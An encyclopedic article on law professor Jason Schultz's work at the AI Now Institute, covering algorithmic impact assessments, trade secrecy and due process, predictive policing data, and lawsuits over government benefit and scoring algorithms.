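# Jason Schultz, the AI Now Institute and legal accountability for government algorithms

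## Schultz's post at AI Now and the institute's annual reports

Jason Schultz is a clinical law professor at New York University (NYU) who studies how older bodies of law, such as privacy, civil rights and intellectual property, can apply to new technology. In the late 2010s, Schultz led law and policy research at the AI Now Institute, an NYU center for the study of AI's social effects. Government agencies were then buying software to help decide how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, or which families a child welfare office investigates. The people affected often could not find out how the software had reached its answer, let alone get a mistake corrected. Schultz and colleagues worked on three remedies: public review before an agency buys a system, lawsuits after it does harm, and constitutional liability for the company that supplies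 it.

An "automated decision system" is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them (the AI Now reports also use "algorithmic decision system"). A vendor is a private company that designs, supplies or runs such a system for an agency. When a vendor is involved, two bodies of law conflict. Procedural due process is the US constitutional right to notice, reasons and a chance to be heard before the state takes away liberty or property, including benefits. Trade secrecy is the legal protection that vendors invoke to keep code, data and design from the public and from people who sue. If the vendor can keep these secret, an official may have to defend a decision that nobody in the agency can explain. Schultz and Kate Crawford, one of AI Now's two founders, called this situation the accountability gap. The agency cannot explain or repair the system, and the vendor, which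 can, does not have to answer in court.

### The institute and the job

AI Now began as a symposium that the White House's National Economic Council convened at NYU's Information Law Institute in July 2016. Boing Boing's *The AI Now Report* (2016) describes the 25-page report that followed, which already urged lawmakers to make clear that neither the federal anti-hacking statute nor the Digital Millennium Copyright Act impedes independent audits of AI systems. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute at NYU in 2017, according to a May 2019 profile by NYU Law. It drew on the university's schools of law, engineering, education and business as well as its data science and mathematics centers, and its outside partners included the American Civil Liberties Union. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker ran Google's Open Research group, and both kept those affiliations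 on the title page of a 2018 report that criticized technology companies at length.

Schultz spent the 2016–17 academic year on leave at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as senior advisor on innovation and intellectual property to Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. The dates come from *Jason M. Schultz*, a profile by the Engelberg Center, the NYU innovation-law center that Schultz co-directs. By September 2018 Schultz was "research lead for law and policy" at AI Now, according to *Closing Statements*, a short NYU Law interview. Schultz held the post while directing NYU's Technology Law and Policy Clinic, where law students represent clients under supervision.

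It is unclear when Schultz's role at AI Now ended. An undated NYU biography lists him as "Area Lead in Law & Policy" at the institute and links to a paper from a 2022 conference, so the title was still on display that year or later. The Engelberg Center's profile doesn't mention AI Now, and neither does socialscience.international's *Jason Schultz*, a fuller profile that includes a year (2024–25) as global head of AI policy at Canva, the design-software company. These omissions may mean the role ended between 2022 and the move to Canva, but they are weak evidence, since the Engelberg profile omits Canva too. None of the three gives an end date.

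### Due process for predictions

Several years before Crawford co-founded AI Now and Schultz became its law and policy lead, they wrote together about the secret use of software to judge people. *Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) starts from what it calls predictive privacy harm, which is damage from personal information that was inferred about someone rather than collected. Its leading example is Target, which mined purchase records to guess which customers were pregnant and used the guesses for marketing. The customers had not told Target they were pregnant, but the guesses were as intimate as disclosures would have been. Better accuracy does not remove the problem, because a correct prediction exposes the person and an incorrect one gives them a false label.

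Prediction can also help landlords evade housing discrimination law. US law forbids advertisements that state a preference for, say, female renters, and enforcers catch offenders by reading the advertisements. A landlord who lets a model pick who sees the listing doesn't have to state a preference in it. In policing, software sends patrols to predicted "hot spots", the extra patrols produce extra arrests, and the arrests go back into the data as evidence that the area was dangerous. The article also describes how Maryland state police used data-sharing hubs to watch activist groups for nineteen months. Fifty-three people, including two Catholic nuns, were classified as "terrorists", and the label was passed to federal databases without any of them having a chance to see or correct it.

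American privacy statutes mostly regulate the collection, processing and disclosure of information. Crawford and Schultz argue that predictive harm can escape all three kinds of regulation. A single web search or "like" is harmless when it is collected. The sensitive fact does not exist yet, and it may emerge only after the last transfer of data, as when an agency pools records from many police departments and then runs a query on them. The standard privacy principles also fall short, because they rely on telling people in advance what will happen to their data and getting their consent, and people cannot consent to a query that nobody has thought of yet. Access rights are limited too. The data broker Acxiom had begun to let people see and correct the data it held on them, but not the analysis it used to assess that data for sale to marketers.

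Crawford and Schultz proposed regulating the fairness of the judgment instead of guarding the data. They drew on public law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court retreated a little and told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the current procedure and the likely value of more safeguards, and the burden that more procedure would place on the government. Crawford and Schultz wanted something similar, which they called procedural data due process, for anyone who uses predictions to sort people, including private companies.

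Notice would come in two stages. A company would first disclose the kinds of predictions it makes and the general sources of its data, and give people a way to learn whether their own data is included. After making a prediction about a particular person or group, it would tell them what it had predicted and, ideally, which data and method it had used. At a minimum, they would get access to an audit trail, a stored record of how the prediction was made. No law at the time required anyone to keep one. An employer that licensed search histories from Google and Bing to rank job applicants, for example, would have to tell every applicant that it had done so.

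At the hearing, the person could examine the input data and the logic applied to it, and correct the record. Where security or business secrets made that impossible, a neutral "data arbiter" would examine them on the public's behalf. Crawford and Schultz suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for this role. The arbiter would also take complaints about bias or financial self-interest. How much process a person got would depend on the stakes, which were highest in health and law enforcement and near the lowest in advertising. In mixed cases, such as Target's pregnancy score, which is both health information and advertising, the stronger protection would apply.

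Constitutional due process binds the government, while most of the article's examples involve companies. The article therefore uses due process as an analogy for designing new regulation, not as a claim that a court could have accepted in 2014. Crawford and Schultz concede that a hearing is no use to someone who never learns about the loan offer or apartment that a model hid from them. For those cases, they propose audits by public agencies or a right to sue for damages fixed by statute. They also leave open exactly when the right to due process would apply to a decision. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, whose earlier work on automated government systems they build on, thought courts would often find a hearing over source code too expensive under the *Mathews* test. She thought such hearings might still be worth pursuing because one challenge can make many later decisions fairer.

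Much of the analogy is unnecessary when a welfare office or a court makes the decision, because due process already applies to them. The remaining problem is the vendor's secrecy, which AI Now's annual reports addressed.

### The annual reports

The best-known demand in the series predates Schultz's involvement, at least as an author. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, October 18, 2017) opened its recommendations by calling on core public agencies, meaning those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, to stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. The AI Now Institute expressly included unreviewed pre-trained models and systems licensed from third parties. The demand was less absolute than it sounds, since a system that met the report's conditions would presumably no longer be a black box. According to Digital Watch's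 *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*, those conditions were that agencies' systems be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to accountability standards.

The report has four authors (Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford) and two editors (Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas). Schultz is not among them, so the 2017 demand should not be attributed to Schultz. The link to the 2014 article is Crawford, who argued at the time that algorithmic decisions should carry the same due process protections as human ones. Crawford also said, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, that an agency can reveal a good deal about how a system works and performs without publishing its code. If that is right, the vendors' usual objection applies to much less than they suggest.

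Schultz's name first appears on the report for 2018. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) has ten authors and makes ten recommendations. One is that vendors that build systems for government should agree to waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that gets in the way of a full audit, and that public buyers should demand the waiver before they sign anything. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues describe corporate secrecy laws as "a barrier to due process".

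A waiver is attractive because it needs only a contract clause, not a new statute. But the agency must be willing to insist on the clause, and Whittaker and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that many will, which is that agencies often adopt these systems under heavy pressure to cut costs and judge them by how much they save. Openness also does not guarantee understanding, since the Houston school district had all the data behind a vendor's ratings of its teachers, but no employee could explain or reproduce the ratings.

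Other cases in the same report have less to do with secrecy than with a lack of review. Los Angeles County did not review a system for predicting danger to children before adopting it in 2013. County leaders ordered a review only after the death of a child whom the system had failed to flag, and that review raised serious questions about whether the system was valid. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its own risk assessment tool so that it recommended "detain" for every immigrant in custody. A trade secrecy waiver would not have prevented this, because the agency made the change deliberately. Boston's school district used an algorithm to design new start times and dropped the plan after a public backlash, partly because lower-income parents could not rearrange their working hours around it. Whittaker and colleagues think earlier consultation would have caught the problem, and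 they point to AI Now's algorithmic impact assessment, a public review that begins before an agency acquires a system.

They preferred existing regulators to a new national AI body. Health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own history and hazards, they argued, and a general AI agency would lack the expertise to regulate them all. They wanted lawmakers to give sector agencies more power to audit and monitor, with the federal regulators of aviation and road safety as models. They also wanted more money for litigation on behalf of people harmed by these systems, and truth-in-advertising rules for vendors' promises. They warned governments that responsibility for a system's failure would ultimately fall on them, not their vendors.

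Whittaker and colleagues use "accountability gap" for the general distance between those who build and profit from AI and those who suffer its effects. This differs from the vocabulary of Crawford and Schultz's articles. From here on, the term refers more narrowly, in a legal sense, to cases where an agency cannot explain an algorithm's decision and the vendor does not have to answer for it.

The next edition, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), had a larger team of sixteen, again including Schultz, and made twelve recommendations. Its tone was harder, most clearly on facial recognition. The 2018 report had called for stringent regulation of facial recognition and of affect recognition, which is software that claims to read emotion or character from a face, and for communities to have a right to refuse both. The 2019 report, as The Next Web listed its recommendations,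 called for regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives, and for government and business to halt facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until the risks had been fully studied and adequate rules were in place.

The institute returned to trade secrecy in *AI Now Comments to EU Whitepaper on AI*. It recommended that agencies not procure or use AI if trade secret or confidentiality claims shield it from independent validation, public review or legal challenge, and that their contracts contain specific waivers.

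### How much of this is Schultz's own view

The bylines of AI Now's 2018 and 2019 reports don't show which parts Schultz wrote. The 2018 report credits ten people without assigning them sections, listing them alphabetically after the two founders, and the 2019 report uses much the same order after Crawford. By signing, Schultz showed that he was willing to stand behind each report as a whole. It seems likely that he drafted the trade secrecy recommendation, since he is an intellectual property lawyer, but his byline is not evidence of that, or of strong opinions on the pages about hiring practices and energy use.

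In the 2018 interview with NYU Law, Schultz called the idea that people can take control of their own data "an outdated notion", a blunter version of the 2014 article's doubt about consent. He also said that questions such as whether someone is dangerous or a good hire raise the stakes for equal protection and due process. The title of his solo 2023 law review article on facial recognition proposes regulating the technology through the right of publicity, the law that lets people control commercial use of their likeness. That proposal is compatible with the 2019 report's call for a halt until rules exist, but it is a different kind of demand because it adapts old legal doctrine.

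Schultz's most recent statement is an August 2026 interview, Singh's *Jason Schultz On Generative AI in Legal Education* (2026). In it, Schultz is more worried about full automation than about the predictive tools of the previous ten or fifteen years, which were at least visible enough for people to litigate or appeal the worst cases. Schultz gives the example of a person whom an AI system denies unemployment benefits. The applicant may have a formal right to appeal, but still has to find a human being who cares enough to step in. Schultz adds that there is often no legible "file" showing where bias entered the decision. The audit trail that Crawford and Schultz asked for in 2014 was meant to provide that record.

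## Public review before an agency buys a system

The hearing that Crawford and Schultz proposed in 2014 comes only after a prediction, when an agency may already depend on the software. In April 2018, lead author Dillon Reisman, with Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, proposed an earlier check in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. A public agency would assess an automated decision system publicly before committing to use it.

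### How an assessment would run

The agency begins by publishing a definition of an automated decision system. A very broad definition would force it to assess even the spell-checker an official uses on meeting notes, while a very narrow one could leave out software that assigns children to schools. Reisman and colleagues would let each agency write a definition that fits its work, so a school district's might cover statistical models for rating teachers. They thought the European Union's legal definition of profiling could be a starting point, but it covers only the evaluation of individuals and would miss policing software that forecasts crime by location. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems must publish a definition, so the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable.

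Next, the agency discloses each system it has or wants, with its purpose, its reach, any internal rules for its use and a timetable. It then assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it would deal with any problems. Reisman and colleagues wanted officials to talk to those communities before the formal comment period opened. The assessment has to cover how people use the system as well as its code, because a judge who misreads a risk score can do as much damage as a bad formula.

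The agency would also plan how outside researchers will examine the system once it is running, for example within six months. Researchers would often need training data or past decisions more than source code, because discrimination may be visible only when many decisions are examined together. The explanation for a single police stop in New York would not have revealed that more than 80 percent of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. The agency would keep a public log of who had access, and the researchers would publish their findings.

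The public then comments, either on each part separately or on the whole assessment. An agency might hide a system, assess it poorly or let a vendor's secrecy claims block access. If it refuses to fix the problem after the comment period, members of the public can take the matter to an oversight body or directly to court. Reisman and colleagues wanted such challenges to be able to keep harmful systems out of use. They proposed no fines and left open which body would hear complaints. A legislature would presumably have to create the right to challenge.

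Finally, the agency repeats the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with new rounds of comment and challenge. If little has changed, a short update is enough.

### The environmental and European models

Much of this review process comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the environment and report the results in an environmental impact statement. Reisman and colleagues concede that these statements have not ended environmental damage, but they say the process has made agencies take the environment more seriously and informed the public about complicated science.

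The environmental process also shows how an assessment can fail. In Corpus Christi, Texas, officials did not foresee that a highway plan would further segregate a historically Black neighborhood, and residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. Lawsuits have gradually strengthened the process by clarifying what an adequate environmental assessment must contain, according to *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessments in several fields by the New York research institute Data & Society. Litigation has been less reliable for minority communities, whom US courts have often failed to protect.

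The European model is the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky uses of personal data. The requirement applies to companies as well as governments, and an organization that finds a high risk must consult its national data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues' proposal adds three things they stress the European process lacks: disclosure of the assessment to the public, review by outside researchers, and a way for individuals to contest the result.

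The difference is somewhat smaller in practice. The regulation tells organizations to seek the views of affected people where appropriate. In 2020 the German public health authority changed how its COVID-19 contact-tracing app would handle data after a public outcry, during which an interest group published its own assessment of the app. But the critics had to assess the app themselves, and the authority had no obligation to answer them.

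### Palantir's free software in New Orleans

Ordinary purchasing rules already provide some scrutiny. In New York City, an agency publishes a request, vendors compete, several oversight offices approve the contract and the comptroller registers it. But an agency can acquire software without buying it. In 2012 the data analysis company Palantir gave New Orleans its Gotham platform for free, which made the deal less visible to the city council.

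*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes how the police used the platform to map social networks and identify gang involvement in murders and shootings. The platform drew on emergency calls, police reports and the cards that officers fill in after street encounters. Neither the public nor key officials knew about the contract or its extensions. A journalist exposed the contract in February 2018, and the mayor's office decided within weeks to let it expire.

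Reisman and colleagues apply the disclosure step to every system before deployment, however the agency acquired it, so in 2012 the police would have had to announce the platform and its purpose. The self-assessment and public comments would then have given the council grounds to object. The same rule would cover the surveillance drone that Seattle's police obtained through a federal grant, and the equipment that police in New York and Los Angeles bought with money from private foundations.

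Reisman and colleagues think New Orleans might have rejected the platform outright, but that assumes the police would have complied. A department could keep a system secret by leaving it off the list. The proposal lets people challenge such an omission, but somebody has to discover the system first, which took six years in New Orleans.

### What a review of police software must look for

Through disclosure, New Orleans would have learned that the platform existed, but not whether its data could be trusted. Richardson and colleagues use the term "dirty data" for records that corrupt, biased or unlawful policing has produced or distorted. These include records of arrests based on planted evidence, and crime figures that commanders have manipulated.

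Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford looked for places where the development or use of predictive policing software overlapped in time with official investigations, court rulings or settlements over police misconduct. They found thirteen, including Chicago, Seattle and Newark, and compared the official findings with public information about each place's software. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

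Saying that bad records were available to a system is a weaker claim than saying the system used them. Police departments and vendors had disclosed so little that Richardson and colleagues often could not connect particular records to a particular system, let alone measure how much bad records had changed its predictions. NYU Law overstated the result when it described all nine places as using algorithms "built on" such data. The count of nine is also slightly uncertain, because the article includes Maricopa County, Arizona, but its appendix lists the evidence there as unclear. Because Richardson and colleagues picked places with documented misconduct, their result cannot show how common the problem is among American police departments.

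The evidence is strongest for Chicago, whose Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of becoming a victim or an offender in a shooting. Most of the inputs came from arrest records. The Justice Department had found a pattern of unconstitutional force by the city's police, and the American Civil Liberties Union had found that many of their street stops were unlawful. Both the force and the stops disproportionately affected Black residents. The list data made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people. More than a third of them had no history of arrest or of being a crime victim, yet almost 70 percent of that group had high risk scores.

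The case against the New Orleans system is more circumstantial. The Justice Department had documented unlawful and discriminatory policing there between 2005 and 2011, and Palantir's platform began using the police department's records in 2012. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned those records first. According to city documents, the victims and offenders the system identified were overwhelmingly young, Black and male, like the people the police had disproportionately targeted. The researchers acknowledge that this match could have other explanations.

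Deleting the worst records would not be enough. HunchLab, a product that forecasts crime by location, tended to rely on calls from the public for minor offenses, on the theory that calls do not reflect police bias. But callers have prejudices too, and the officer who responds decides whether to record a crime. Some crimes leave no police record, and vendors have no established way to correct for the missing records. A reviewer therefore needs to ask how and when the police made the records and which offenses they ignored. None of the reform agreements in the study restricted the later use of data from the years of misconduct.

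### The objections

Police departments have little incentive to ask such questions about themselves. Reisman and colleagues expected some agencies to treat the self-assessment as a formality, so they included the right to challenge. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) found grounds for the same worry in the history of other impact assessments. They argue that institutions tend to turn questions of ethics and justice into compliance exercises, and that assessing an impact does not necessarily mean addressing a harm. Public participation does not make an agency accountable to the public either, because the agency can listen to every comment and then go ahead. Accountability therefore depends largely on whether a court or oversight body can stop the agency.

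The Data & Society study, by much the same team, adds that an assessment can measure the wrong thing. An "impact" is whatever an institution has decided to measure, such as a hiring program's different error rates for men and women, and it can be far removed from the actual harm, such as someone unfairly losing a job. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled, and the report did not use the word "refugee". Software can also do harm while working as intended. Facial recognition that never makes a mistake may still frighten people away from a protest, which a test of its accuracy would not measure.

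Reisman and colleagues asked agencies to consider whether a system demeans a group as well as whether it denies people benefits or opportunities, and they relied on public comments to raise what officials had overlooked. Public comment can work for a neighborhood with active organizations, but it is less promising for people who are scattered or who do not know that the system affects them.

Schultz and his coauthors warned that without funding, outside review could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities that help them, and that in-house auditors might be too close to the agency to be critical. They suggested paying for an independent office similar to an inspector general's, or setting money aside for external auditors. They did not estimate the cost, so it is hard to judge how many systems a city could afford to review properly.

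### What governments adopted

New York City considered compulsory disclosure before AI Now published its proposal. In *Confronting Black Boxes*, Richardson (2019) describes how successive drafts weakened the requirement. In August 2017 James Vacca, a council member who had been unable to answer constituents' questions about automated decisions, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish their source code. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft required only a public list of systems and their purposes. The version that the council passed unanimously in December had no disclosure requirements and created a task force.

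That bill became law in January 2018, three months before the impact assessment proposal, so the proposal cannot have inspired it. Whittaker held AI Now's seat on the task force.

By April 2019, almost a year after the mayor announced its outside members, the task force had not agreed on a definition of an automated decision system, which would be the first step of an assessment. It had not reviewed any system the city used, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked to, and the city did not plan to give them a list. AI Now responded by publishing its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. Letting each agency write its own definition, as Reisman and colleagues proposed, might have avoided the deadlock, but it would also have let a reluctant agency choose a narrow one.

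The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) released its report in November, with recommendations that were only advisory. Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the city could have produced the same report without convening anyone. The mayor also created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson dismissed the post as a way for the city to look as if it had done something. Human Rights Watch (2019) criticized the new oversight for exempting the police's investigative tools. In 2020, the officer published a directory of algorithmic tools, which was a partial version of the list that the council had dropped.

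That December, AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report", meaning an outside coalition's counterpart to an official one. Richardson, the institute's director of policy research, edited it, and Schultz is not among the listed contributors. The report called for an impact assessment before any agency acquires or develops a system, and it went further than the 2018 proposal in several ways. Agencies would have to explain a decision within 20 days of a request, or within five business days if it concerned something as urgent as public benefits. People injured by a system could sue. The coalition also told agencies to reject contracts that make them cover a vendor's legal liability, and named the software company SAS Institute as one that asked for such terms.

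Schultz also argued for impact assessments in Pennsylvania. According to NYU Law, he, Richardson and two NYU colleagues submitted comments in November 2018 on a pilot tool that estimated for judges how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They proposed an assessment with public input and regular progress reports.

Canada went further than New York and made assessments compulsory. A 2019 directive from the Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, required an algorithmic impact assessment from agencies that used automated decision systems and from vendors that used them to serve an agency. Data & Society found that the Canadian rules "reflect aspects of AI Now's proposal", though this doesn't show that Canada borrowed the idea. The Canadian assessment was an electronic survey that Watkins and colleagues described as "checklist-style", which is close to what Reisman and colleagues had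 feared. In the US Congress, a 2019 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have required assessments from companies with large numbers of users, whereas AI Now's proposal was for public agencies.

Cities can also carry out assessments voluntarily. Data & Society produced the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* with the GovAI Coalition and released it in May 2026 to help city staff consult residents before adopting an AI system. The toolkit recommends publishing the results but gives residents no formal way to challenge them. According to the toolkit, in-person consultation requires two 90-minute sessions, an accessible room, trained interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the community organizations that help.

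## Lawsuits against agencies and the fight over trade secrets

Reviewing software before an agency buys it doesn't help people whose benefits the agency has already cut. By 2018, lawyers in several states had gone to court over decisions made with such software, each working in a separate field such as health, education or criminal justice. That June, AI Now invited many of them to NYU Law to compare methods. Its partners were the law school's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The guests included legal aid lawyers from Arkansas, public defenders from Washington, DC, and researchers from Microsoft and Columbia University. *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), an unsigned AI Now report, summarizes the day. Schultz moderated the session on software that scores schoolteachers.

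AI Now and the center held a second workshop in June 2019, and Schultz's role in it is clearer than in the first. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) wrote the report, *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, and each moderated sessions. Schultz moderated one on Illinois's biometric privacy law and another, "You Won! Now What?", which revisited cases from the first workshop to find out what the victories had changed.

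### Home care in Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and eat. Arkansas's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance to people with low incomes, paid for an aide to visit her 56 hours a week, the maximum. At a routine reassessment in 2016, the assessor typed Dobbs's answers into a computer and told her she would get 32 hours. Her condition had not improved, and the assessor could not explain the cut.

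Nurses used to decide how much care each person needed. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which used about 60 of the assessor's entries to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. For some people, one point on a single item changed their care by dozens of hours a month. Almost half of the people in the program lost services, according to the Eighth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in a later case, *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

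The department defended the algorithm as more objective than its nurses. Federal Medicaid officials took a similar view and later told the state they would not approve a return to professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. But the software had errors that nobody in the department had noticed. In federal court, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas asked the algorithm's designer to work out which category Ethel Jacobs, a plaintiff, belonged in. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. A vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

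Legal Aid won because of inadequate notice, in two different senses, and not because of these errors. The federal case was about what the department told each person. In November 2016 the judge ordered the department to explain cuts in plain terms and to refer specifically to its method and the person's health. The department rewrote its letters and went back to using the algorithm. Dobbs, who had briefly regained her hours, lost them again.

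The state case was about what the department had told the public when it adopted the rule. Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the algorithm on anyone in the state until it adopted the rule properly. According to the department, the judge found that its public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. An agency can fix that defect by publishing a better notice, without changing the algorithm.

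The department issued an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. The judge held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but the state's supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The department introduced a replacement in January 2019. Nurses from a company called Optum question people at home, and a second algorithm sorts the answers into tiers. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge some improvements, including modest discretion for nurses over the number of hours. But the new tool found about 30 percent of the people in the program ineligible at their latest assessment, although the eligibility criteria were the same and their health had not improved. The department now called the algorithm "tiering logic" and left it out of the public notice for the new rule, even though it had just lost a case over a very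 similar omission. This time state legislators ordered a review of the system and the vendor contracts.

### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

Idaho itself claimed trade secrecy for a formula it had built to set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell by as much as 40 percent, the state refused to disclose the calculation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and the court ordered the state to hand over the formula, so the plaintiffs could challenge the calculation as well as the letters announcing the cuts. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was unreliable and arbitrary enough to violate due process. The ruling went further than those in Arkansas, which did not decide whether the algorithm was sound.

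An earlier order blocking the cuts had restored about $30 million a year in aid, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state promised in the settlement to adopt a new tool, and it chose the Supports Intensity Scale. The tool's publisher, a professional association, would not let people in the program see the user's manual. In 2023, a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). The state could get the manual released or choose another tool. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

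In March 2025, the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state's health department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). The judge accepted that the department had made serious efforts, but not that it had taken every reasonable step, and ordered it to pay a year of the plaintiffs' legal fees for monitoring the settlement. That September, more than eight years after the court approved the settlement, Idaho was still choosing an assessment tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The delay has hurt people already in the program less than it might have, because the settlement protects their old budgets for now. In 2019, however, the state refused to guarantee newcomers the same level of services.

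Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to score teachers by their students' test results, at first to award bonuses and later to punish low scores. SAS kept its code and data secret and let the union's expert examine the system only under tight restrictions. The expert found it impossible to interpret, which supported the union's claim that teachers could lose their jobs over scores they could not check. The teachers won the right to go to trial, which is how the AI Now Institute described the result. A year later, Richardson and colleagues listed the case less precisely as a win on due process grounds. The district settled in 2017, before a trial took place, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

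Both courts left the vendor's trade secrets intact. The Houston judge thought the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave SAS's secrets alone, and the Idaho ruling gave the state a similar choice. Due process limits how an agency may use a secret system but doesn't force the vendor to disclose it. A vendor that values secrecy more than the contract can leave, as Idaho's did. This supports the waiver that AI Now recommended in 2018, because a state that asks for one before signing learns early whether the vendor will refuse.

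### What a win leaves in place

Oregon's case was the simplest. Disability Rights Oregon sued in April 2017 after people lost hours of care without notice or explanation, and it discovered that the state had built a 30 percent cut for everyone into its assessment tool. The state had no legal justification and could see what had happened in Idaho, so it quickly accepted a court order that restored everyone's hours and the previous version of the tool. Two years later, contractors were still developing a replacement, and nobody knew how many hours it would allow. The state was still under the pressure to save money that had led to the cut.

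The victory in Washington, DC, was narrower, because the ruling covered only one boy. He had pleaded guilty to robbery, partly because the deal promised probation, and behaved perfectly while awaiting sentence. Then SAVRY, an assessment the court had used since 2004, rated him at high risk of violence, which ruled out probation. His lawyers challenged SAVRY under the rules for scientific evidence and found only two studies of its validity, one about 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. The judge excluded the assessment. The two workshop reports give different reasons for the decision. The 2018 report cites the lack of validation, while the case summary in the 2019 report cites errors in adding up the boy's score. The judge later rotated off the court, and the current judges order the assessment even when defense lawyers object.

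Richardson and colleagues conclude that "litigation, at best, has been effective in pausing demonstrably bad ideas." They would judge a lawsuit by whether it changes how the agency works. The Idaho lawsuit came closest to doing so, because the settlement made officials consult the people in the program, who raised problems with the services and the rates the state paid. Only a few of the resulting recommendations concerned the formula. Ritchie Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho still wondered whether the lawsuit should have opposed automated benefit decisions altogether. The question was hard because the software had raised some people's benefits and had sometimes corrected for human bias.

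One Michigan case did change how the state made its decisions. The state had matched people who received food assistance against felony warrants and wrongly cut off more than 19,000 of them. A federal court prohibited the state from disqualifying people by computer match unless someone had considered the individual case, and most class members received $3,120 in back benefits. The court may have been able to regulate the decision, and not just the letter announcing it, because the plaintiffs could rely on the federal food assistance statute as well as the right to notice.

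### What the 2019 report recommended

Several of the report's recommendations go beyond what a judge could order. One is that researchers and advocates should track vendors that lose in one market and move to another. The report's example is SAS, which had largely given up rating teachers in the United States and was working with the World Bank to sell the method in poorer countries. But the recommendation relies on volunteers and does not require a vendor to tell a new customer about an old lawsuit.

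The recommendations on criminal cases would require changes to court rules and prosecutors' practices. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused. In Florida, undercover officers bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they could not identify and took his picture with a phone. Facial recognition software returned several possible matches, but an analyst sent the officers only one, Willie Allen Lynch, who received an eight-year sentence. Lynch argued that he should have seen the other photographs before trial. An appeals court rejected his argument because he could not show that the other men looked like the suspect, which would have been hard to show without the photographs.

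Kentrell Hickerson, whom a New Orleans court sentenced to 100 years on conspiracy and related charges, learned from the press that the city's police had been using Palantir's platform to map social ties. The central question in his case was whether he belonged to a gang. He asked for a new trial to see what the platform had produced about him, but the judge accepted the prosecution's word that the platform had played no role.

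The report proposes that prosecutors open their whole file to the defense whenever a case involves an automated system, so that disclosure no longer depends on what they consider favorable to the defense. It also proposes that they list the tools police used on a suspect, with each tool's purpose and data. Open files would have helped Lynch, but Hickerson might still have lost, because a prosecutor who does not think a tool was involved will not list it.

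Richardson and colleagues wanted other states to copy Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, including its fines for each violation. The law requires companies to give written notice and get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and it lets people sue them directly. The amusement park company Six Flags took the thumbprint of a 14-year-old on a school trip without his mother's permission. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let her sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. That matters because people may find out that a company has their data but never learn how it used the data.

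In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan is a separate violation of the law. White Castle estimated that this could have cost it more than $17 billion. In August 2024, the legislature weakened the law so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

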